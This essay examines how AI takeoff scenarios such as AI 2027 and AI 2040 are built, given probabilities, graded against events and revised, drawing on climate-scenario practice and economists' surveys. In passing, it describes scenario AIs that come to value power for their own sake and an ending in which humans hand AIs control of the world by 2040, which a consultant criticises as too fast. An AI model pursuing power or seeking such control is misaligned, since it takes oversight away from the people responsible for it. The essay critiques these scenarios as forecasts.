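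The 10,000 futures also lack stories. One of them may have high incomes and falling emissions, with no account of which governments or technologies brought that about. For AI, scenario discovery could supply both a probability for a group of model runs and a story describing one run from that group.

### Why a detailed story is unlikely

*AI 2027* can be much less likely than any of its main claims. The whole scenario comes true only if every claim does, so it can't be more likely than the least likely claim. Suppose a scenario makes five claims, and each has a 70 percent chance of being true if the ones before it are. The chance that all five are true is 0.7^5, or about 17 percent, and with ten such claims it falls below 3 percent.

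Lifland told AXRP that a vague scenario is more likely to be right, but a specific one gives readers something to disagree with. The team tried to choose the most likely outcome on the big questions, such as the timeline and how involved the government gets, and then had to fill in details that it knew were individually improbable. For example, the AIs in the story come to value things that are useful for almost any goal, such as power, for their own sake. Lifland recalled giving that outcome perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance, and he thought any other specific prediction about the AIs' goals would also be unlikely.

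Readers tend to judge a detailed scenario more likely than a less detailed one, because details make a story easier to imagine. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in the following year. One group judged the chance of a break for any reason, and its average estimate was 0.14 percent. The other group judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* relations would break, and its estimates averaged 0.47 percent. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it includes the first, but the invasion made a break easier to imagine by supplying a cause.

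News coverage can also turn a worst case into a prediction. In 2002, a planning office in the US Defense Department asked the consulting firm Global Business Network for a scenario of sudden climate change. The consultants described a shutdown of Atlantic currents, 5 to 6°F of cooling in much of the northern hemisphere by 2020 and 400 million migrants. They acknowledged that this was at the edge of what was plausible. *Global-Change Scenarios* recounts that the London *Observer* claimed to have obtained the report secretly, and other newspapers suggested that officials had suppressed it because it called for urgent action. The department had to explain that the report was a consultant's speculation and not official policy.

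To avoid this, *Global-Change Scenarios* suggests treating a story as one example of a "thick slice" of similar futures. The slice for *AI 2027* might be all futures in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence within 18 months and before 2030. This slice has clear boundaries, so forecasters can give it a probability and later check whether what happened falls within it. Readers can also see which parts of the story the authors would defend and which, like the leaked memo, they wouldn't.

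#### The most likely year and the median

The date in the title also needs explaining, because 2027 was close to the authors' modal year, while their medians were later. An invented forecast shows how both can be true. Suppose the chance that AGI arrives is 8 percent in 2026, 17 percent in 2027, 14 percent in 2028 and 11 percent in 2029, with the remaining 50 percent spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, even though there is an 83 percent chance that AGI does not arrive that year, and the median is the end of 2029.

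A story has to choose some year, and the mode is reasonable if the purpose is to show one plausible future, but it misleads readers who take it as a best estimate. They would have been particularly misled about the superhuman coder, which arrives in March 2027 in the story. According to the AI Futures Project, the old timelines model gave December 2028, and Lifland's own median was 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes. He now thinks 2030 was closer to the truth.

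The reasoning was published, and people who read only the title are partly to blame for the mistake. But more people see a title than a footnote. Adding "our most likely year, with a one in six chance", or whatever the right figure was, beside the date would have taken only one line.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Even a clear probability can mislead readers who don't know what it is conditional on. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project's supporting documents implied that its forecast dates allowed for delays such as government intervention. But the group hadn't thought much about this, and some of its forecasters explicitly assumed there would be no such delays, so its published forecasts rested on different assumptions. Since August, all of them have been conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible.

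Someone who wants to know what will really happen has to add the chance of a slowdown. Take a 50 percent chance, the middle of the November forecasts' range, that AI surpasses top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. If a reader thinks there's a 30 percent chance of a serious slowdown, and that the milestone would then have only a 10 percent chance of arriving in time, the overall probability is

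0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%

The group considers the conditional forecast more informative than a guess at how much governments will intervene. That is true for officials deciding whether to intervene, just as officials deciding on climate policy needed emissions scenarios that assumed no new policy. But a university planning its courses for 2030 has little influence over AI policy and needs the overall probability. If it uses the conditional forecast, it will prepare for AI too early, much as a coastal town that took RCP8.5 as its expected future would build its sea wall too high.

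### Is AI 2040 a forecast or a recommendation?

The IPCC distinguishes descriptive scenarios, which explore where events might lead, from normative ones, which start from a desired or feared outcome and look for a route to it. It classed SRES as descriptive. *AI 2027* is also mostly descriptive, but *AI 2040* combines a recommended deal with a forecast of its effects.

A consultant paid by the AI Futures Project to criticise drafts of *AI 2040* thinks this combination is the scenario's biggest problem. The project asked the consultant to publish the remaining objections when *AI 2040* came out, and didn't review them first. The consultant calls *AI 2040* an "optimistic forecast" that leaves out futures the authors consider unrealistic as well as those they consider bad, so readers can't tell whether an event is in the story because the authors want it, would put up with it, or couldn't think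 of a realistic way to avoid it.

The ending is the clearest example. By 2038, making AI safe has become a science. People begin to trust AIs in 2039 and hand them control of the world in 2040. The consultant would prefer a far slower handover, because most people couldn't understand such a change, let alone agree to it, in two years. Readers can't tell from the story whether its authors also want a slower handover but consider it politically impossible.

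The consultant also argues that choosing how optimistic to be is political. If well-known advocates of AI safety publish a plan with centuries of scientific progress in a few years, people who want to go more slowly may look unreasonable. For this reason, and because the right pace would depend on how safety research goes and what voters want, the consultant advised the authors to remove all dates after the deal begins, but they put 2040 in the title.

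The consultant also has two criticisms of the forecast itself. He or she thinks the scenario exaggerates the race between the two governments, because fear of unrest at home will make both cautious. The consultant also thinks the authors accept a fast takeoff too readily, given that AI has changed the world much less than its test scores would have led people to expect.

Kokotajlo answered that he was sympathetic to the criticisms in general but rejected the one about takeoff. He wrote that he had been publishing predictions since 2021, and that he had overestimated some effects of AI, such as its use for persuasion, but underestimated others, including AI companies' revenue. He also counts AI that speeds up AI research as a real-world effect, and probably the most important one. This is a fair defence of his record, but it doesn't settle whether readers can separate what the authors want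 from what they expect. Another reader pointed out that supplements and expandable sections discuss how desirable and plausible various policies are, but most readers of a long scenario won't open them.

A simple remedy would be to label each main event in the text as "recommended" or "expected". The deal would be recommended and cheating by other countries expected, while the handover in 2040 would get whichever label the authors intend. The labels would also show which events need a probability. One reader argued that the whole scenario was too unlikely to be worth thinking about. That would be a serious objection to a forecast, but for a recommendation it matters more whether working towards the deal improves the outcome, including in the likely case that governments adopt only part of it. Lempert and colleagues' method suits that question because a team could use it to test the deal with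 late inspections, or without China, and see when the deal does more harm than good.

### Economists' forecasts for three kinds of AI progress

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found a workable compromise between scenarios without probabilities and a single forecast. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, they described three levels of AI capability and asked people how likely each was by 2030 and what would happen to the American economy at each level. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public.

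| AI progress by 2030 | What AI can do | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Does half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day; unloads dishwashers in some homes | 39% |
| Moderate | Does almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days; drives taxis anywhere people can | 47% |
| Rapid | Surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks; does years of research in months or days | 14% |

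The survey avoids the problem of unclear boundaries by asking which of three descriptions would fit the world *best*. Every possible future therefore belongs to one of them, and the probabilities add up to 100 percent. The descriptions cover only what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people. Participants could still expect regulation or slow adoption to keep AI out of use, so they could forecast its abilities without also forecasting its effect on the economy.

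The median economist expected the economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year in the long run, taking all three possibilities into account, and by 3.5 percent if progress is rapid. If these medians behave roughly like averages, growth in the other two cases would average about 2.3 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, calculates that growth of 3.5 rather than 2.5 percent would make the American economy 25 percent larger by 2050.

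Other effects of rapid progress would be easier to notice. The economists expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from about 62 to 55 percent by 2050, and they expected AI to cause about half of that decline, or 10 million lost jobs. They also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80 percent of the country's wealth, a share last reached in 1939.

The economists' growth forecasts are far below the growth models' results. Their 80 percent range for growth in 2050 after rapid AI progress is 1 to 7 percent, while growth reaches 15.4 percent in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, where AI still can't do physical work. The economists cite the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, the time it takes to build power plants and factories, and the lack of any precedent for double-digit growth in a rich country. The first two reasons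 are strong for 2030 but weaker for 2050, because the twenty years in between allow time for building and adoption. The lack of precedent carries less weight, because machines that do nearly everything better than people would also be unprecedented.

Karger and colleagues also found that experts' long-run forecasts differ mainly because experts disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Economists who accept a takeoff scenario's dates may therefore leave their growth forecasts almost unchanged. To change those forecasts, the scenario would also have to show how companies put the AI to work and what happens to the tasks that AI can't do.

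The 14 percent estimate is dated, because the survey closed eight months before METR's assessment of research at Anthropic. It also isn't directly comparable with the November forecasts, since rapid progress also requires robots that can work in any home or factory. Because the survey has separate questions about progress and its effects, a team can replace one answer and keep the other. If the team raises the probability of rapid progress to 50 percent and accepts the economists' growth figures, expected growth rises only from 2.5 to 2.9 percent a year. If it also raises growth under rapid progress from the economists' 3.5 percent to 15 percent, expected growth is almost 9 percent.

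## Scoring a scenario against events and revising it

The first date in a scenario passes soon after publication, and from then on anyone can compare the scenario with events. When the two differ, its writers have to find out what kind of mistake they made. If a number was wrong, they can change it and rerun the model. If no sensible number would have produced what happened, the equation is wrong. If the events in the story didn't happen, or happened in a different order, they need a new story. Climate researchers have made all three kinds of mistake since the 1990s.

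### What climate projections got wrong

In *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth* (2021), Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues compared the IPCC's no-policy scenarios with what happened between 2005 and 2017. They split emissions into four factors:

emissions = population × income per person × energy per dollar of income × emissions per unit of energy

The growth rate of emissions is roughly the sum of the growth rates of its factors, so it is easy to trace an error to its source. Suppose a scenario has population growing 1.2 percent a year, income per person growing 2.5 percent, energy per dollar falling 1.3 percent, and emissions per unit of energy staying constant. Emissions then grow about 2.4 percent a year. If they actually grow 1.6 percent, and income per person grows 1.7 percent while the other factors change as expected, income per person accounts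 for the whole 0.8-point error.

Burgess and colleagues similarly found that, even before the pandemic, emissions had grown more slowly than in the baselines, largely because income per person had also grown more slowly. They thought incomes were unlikely to catch up with the baselines before mid-century.

The baselines assume no climate policy, which could explain why emissions were lower than projected but not much of a gap in income. A better defence of the projections is that they were tested over only twelve years, which included the 2008 financial crisis. But crises recur, and the projections don't include any. If a modeller only lowers the growth rate after each crisis, the projections will probably be too high again after the next one, so this miss may call for an equation that includes crises.

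Changing a parameter was not enough to correct forecasts for solar power. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections from integrated assessment models of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6 percent a year, and none was above 6 percent. Costs actually fell 15 percent a year, or about 80 percent over the decade, compared with 23 percent in the average projection and less than 46 percent in the fastest.

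Many of the models had a built-in minimum cost or a limit on how fast solar power could expand. A modeller who entered faster learning could still get the wrong answer because of the minimum cost. Way and colleagues instead let costs fall with cumulative production. They used forecasting methods that researchers had tested on more than 50 technologies, using only the data available before each forecast.

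The recent update of the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) changed the numbers but left the storylines largely alone. In the original middle-of-the-road pathway, world population peaks at 9.4 billion around 2070. In IIASA's 2024 version, it peaks at a little over 10 billion around 2080. The economic teams also replaced their starting data. Keeping the storylines was reasonable, since a world of regional rivalry still makes sense with a few hundred million more people. But the storylines contain so few dated claims that hardly any data could have shown any of them to be wrong.

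### What to write down before the first check

A takeoff scenario usually makes many claims with specific dates. For each one, the authors should record the quantity, the scenario's value for it, the model's range, the data source and the date of the check. They also need to decide how to combine the results and who will grade the claims. They have to do all of this before the data arrive, because choices made afterwards will look like excuses.

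Some claims can't be scored yet because their deadlines haven't passed. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades a 2024 essay that forecast AGI by 2027, marks such claims as "open" or "pending". It also does not count AI revenue as a success, despite favourable headlines, because revenue was well below the essay's figure of roughly $100 billion a year.

### How AI 2027 has scored

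The AI Futures Project has graded its AI 2027 scenario twice, first in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) and again in its August forecast update. Both gradings express progress as a pace, where 100 percent means that events are on schedule. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario was published. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion two months later, in June 2025, but OpenAI reached that value in October. The increase took about six months instead of two, so the pace was about a third.

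| Claim in *AI 2027* | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, mid-2025 | 85% (from 72%) | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Company valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| Lag of the best Chinese models, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 7 months |
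| China merges its AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign by August 2026 |
| Public attention to AI | Rises | No rise in the chosen survey by August 2026 |
| Leading company secure against criminal hackers and insiders | Mid-2026 | Not against AI agents |

In February, overall progress was at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. In August, AI Futures Project put it at roughly 70 to 90 percent, depending on the metrics and the type of average. Revenue was the measure most clearly ahead of the scenario, and it was still growing quickly. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $45 billion by May 2026, while the scenario has the leading company reaching $55 billion during 2026.

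The group's largest error was its forecast of public attention to AI. The forecasters wonder whether they chose a poor measure, because AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier even though the survey results hadn't changed. They may be right, but anyone who replaces a measure after a missed forecast should keep reporting the old one too.

The group that graded its own scenario in February also had to choose how to average the results. It averaged over categories, which gives between 58 and 66 percent. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75 percent, and their median is 84 percent. The group prefers categories because seven of the fifteen predictions were about compute. That reason is sensible, but it would be more convincing if the group had chosen the method before seeing the results.

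The August score excludes expired predictions, including the missed benchmark prediction for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025. Removing the benchmark prediction should raise the score, while removing the compute predictions may lower it, since compute was mostly on pace. So the higher score in August doesn't necessarily mean that AI progress had sped up.

Not every scoring choice favoured the scenario. AI's speedup of software research scored badly mainly because AI Futures Project had overestimated it at the start. By late 2025, the group's estimate had only reached the level it had assumed for early 2025. The group told a reader that the grade was arguably too harsh, because the speedup did grow during the year.

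Outside assessments have been both more and less favorable. *Checking in on AI-2027*, from autumn 2025, estimated that events were running about one month behind the scenario. Since only five or six months had passed, that delay means a pace of roughly 80 percent of the scenario's. It also found that every prediction for August had essentially come true by the end of September, which was too generous, since the best SWE-bench score was still only 81 percent at the end of the year.

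*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gave a harsher assessment, comparing *AI 2027* with data on how employees of OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80 percent reliability, the tasks AI can do in the scenario are more than 100 times as long as those it managed at the two companies. Naam's figures imply a real task length of roughly 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

This doesn't contradict the group's finding that METR's time horizon was on pace, because METR measures tidy test tasks. But takeoff models use that measure to predict when real work will be automated. Redwood Research had estimated that tasks inside AI companies are only two or three times harder for AI than METR's, so either one of the estimates is far off or they measure different things. Some employees may have given AI tasks that nobody could do, an objection Naam discusses.

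Naam also found that the gap widened between June and October 2026. Unless this happened only because employees handed over harder tasks as AI improved, the model would need a new equation for how test results translate into work, not just the new parameter that would account for a constant gap.

### Turning a pace into a date

The AI Futures Project gets a date from the pace by stretching the story's calendar. Its published dates fit this rule:

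new date = April 2025 + (months from April 2025 to the event in the story) / pace

An automated coder is slightly less capable than the superhuman coder of March 2027. The group's dates imply that the automated coder arrives in the story around January 2027, after 21 months. Superintelligence arrives after 32 months.

| Pace | Automated coder | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | March 2028 | September 2029 |
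| 65% | December 2027 | May 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | October 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | March 2028 |

The choice of average changes the predicted date by 11 months. February's lowest figure, 58 percent, gives an automated coder in April 2028, and its highest, 84 percent, gives May 2027. Kokotajlo didn't rely heavily on the method, which moved his forecast by one month in August.

The rule also assumes a constant pace. In February the group expected growth in training compute and staff to slow. With that slowdown included, a pace of 65 percent implied takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030, up to a year later than the simple calculation gave.

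A more basic problem is that a single speed factor can delay events but not reorder them. At 65 percent speed, the eleven months from automated coder to superintelligence become seventeen, even though slow progress in 2025 is weak evidence about how fast AI would improve itself later.

The rule also applies to the story's misses. In the story, China merges its AI projects about 15 months after publication. At 75 percent of the story's pace, this should happen around December 2026, and at 60 percent, around May 2027. By the group's own method, August was too early to call it a miss. If the merger hasn't happened by the middle of 2027, a pace in that range can't explain the delay.

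The November evidence goes against a constant pace. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR is right about Anthropic, AI's acceleration of AI progress is five months ahead of the scenario. That is 24 months of the scenario in 19 months, a pace of 126 percent, on a measure close to the one that had lagged badly in February. Meanwhile, the Chinese merger was late or not coming. Shifting the scenario's dates can't produce a world in which AI companies are rich and speeding up their research before Beijing has reorganised anything.

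### Forecasts that moved both ways

The group's dates moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. The milestones in the table differ because the group changed which ones it reported. An automated coder comes first, then a superhuman AI researcher, then AGI.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
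| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The later dates at the start of 2026 came mostly from the repairs to the timelines model, but the news in 2025 had also been undramatic. Ryan Greenblatt had seen good arguments for very fast progress that year. In August, his *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) noted that METR's task length was doubling every 135 days, compared with 210 days historically, but there had been no large jump.

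The April, August and November 2026 updates all moved dates earlier. Three changes in one direction should make a forecaster suspicious, because anyone who can predict the next change should make it now. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought much of November's change came from people catching up on evidence they should have used months before. He still put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50 percent.

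Other forecasters have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that even AI experts had expected too little. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and someone who read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have forecast well.

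Forecasters also err in different directions on different quantities. In the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, participants expected a SWE-bench score of 88 percent by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81 percent. They also underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. Adjusting a whole scenario on the assumption that forecasters are too slow would therefore make some of its numbers less accurate.

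#### Which part of the scenario the evidence concerns

Two objections to the November forecasts help in deciding what to revise. A recent post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread the blogger began in 2024, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have each doubled their pace once, OpenAI in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic in late 2025. If coding agents caused Anthropic's speedup, OpenAI should presumably have sped up again at about the same time. Perhaps Anthropic just benefited from reasoning models later.

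In that case the model needs a single step up in the pace rather than a feedback that keeps getting stronger. After a single step, Anthropic's progress in 2027 would stay on its new straight line, but if AI is driving the speedup, the line should keep bending upwards.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's report is evidence about the automation of AI research, but not about how long a superhuman AI researcher would need to build an AI that beats experts at everything else. That second step may depend on slow data collection in other fields. A team that accepts METR's estimate should therefore move the date of automated research and keep the same interval between the two steps.

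### When a number falls seven times faster

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. These data may not fit the takeoff models' equations. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code.

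METR researchers analysed the figures two days later. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. On this fit, the loss fell by about 0.12 from February to November, more than in the previous three years together.

In the AI Futures Project's model, a single quantity, effective compute, determines how capable an AI is. Each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If loss measured effective compute well, the index should have jumped in 2026. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish summary of METR's work, neither that index nor METR's own shows a break at that time.

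The opposite happened earlier. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability. That difference equals about a year and a half of progress at the current rate of 15 points a year. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for good results. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that loss does not measure this stage at all.

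So a new equation could give pretraining and later training separate terms:

capability growth = a × (yearly fall in loss) + b

Here b is the growth from everything after pretraining. Ivanov gives a first estimate in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Open-weight models with the same loss still improved 52 percent as fast as the best open-weight models, with a range of 35 to 75 percent.

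If the same split applied to the leading companies, about 8 of the 15 points a year would come from b and 7 from falling loss. If the loss then fell seven times faster, growth would rise to almost 60 points a year, which nobody has observed. Adding the two terms therefore doesn't fit the observations either, at least with these values. According to Techkoll's summary, METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use longer answers, which could hide gains in pretraining.

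Before adding more terms, a forecaster should check whether anything unusual happened to the underlying trend. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and used all the accumulated research at once. The loss has fallen by an average of about 0.05 a year since 2022. If this explanation is right, a forecaster should use a figure near 0.05 for 2027, not 0.156. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also mentions doubts about the measurement, including the small amount of test data and a change in how the models split text.

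It would be hard to settle this with thirteen models, only a few of them from after the break. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a good test for such cases, which is to fit several curves to part of the data and see which one best predicts the rest. By that test, three of four measures of capability had accelerated with the arrival of reasoning models. There isn't enough data yet to test loss this way, so a team could run the old and new equations side by side until mid-2027. If the fall in loss slows to about 0.05 a year, the catch-up explanation is the better one and the team can keep the old equation.

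Loss may also become less informative if companies agree to limits based on it. Pachocki wants AI developers to adopt such limits and not go past them until they can monitor their models better. A company that had reached a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, so its loss would stay the same while its models improved. Ivanov estimates that the limit would at most halve the speed of progress.

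### A schedule for revisions and a rule for retiring a scenario

The AI Futures Project hasn't published its quarterly updates on schedule. It delayed the update for the second quarter of 2026 until mid-August to finish *AI 2040*, then published the next one early because of METR's report. A workable schedule needs both regular dates and a rule for when to publish early.

| When | What to check | What the team may change |
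|---|---|---|
| Every quarter | Recorded claims against new data; which model runs still match | Parameters and dates |
| Every six months | Old and new equations on data that neither was fitted to | Equations |
| Every year | The order of events and the reasons people have for acting | The story |
| Within two weeks of a result the model gave less than a 1% chance | The data first, then parameters, equations and story, in that order | Whatever caused the miss |

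The threshold in the last row has to be low. With fifteen independent metrics and a threshold of 5 percent, there is a 54 percent chance (1 − 0.95^15) that at least one triggers a review by luck, even if the model is perfect. At 1 percent, the chance is 14 percent. With the 1 percent threshold, METR's November estimate would have waited for the quarterly check unless a second metric supported it, because the AI Futures Project's boldest forecast had given it a probability of just under 4 percent. That wait seems right for a figure that METR said could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

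Someone who didn't write the scenario should do the yearly check. They should grade the claims on the original list, including expired ones, and report the pace of compute, capability, revenue and politics separately.

A team should retire a scenario if either of these things happens:

1. At two quarterly checks in a row, fewer than 5 percent of the model runs that match the data contain the story's main sequence of events.
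2. An event that later chapters depend on hasn't happened by the date that the slowest plausible pace gives.

If the model has just failed a check, the team has to repair it before applying the first test. The main sequence in *AI 2027* is a fast takeoff soon after coding is automated, and the November forecasts raised the estimated probability of that. Its chapters on China in mid-2027 could still fail the second test.

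A retired scenario should stay available with its text unchanged, under a dated notice that explains why it was retired and names its replacement. The AI Futures Project did something similar in November 2025, when it added a dated note to *AI 2027* about what the year in the title meant. RCP8.5 had no such notice when its emissions became implausible, and researchers who download the data today still have to learn elsewhere that they are.
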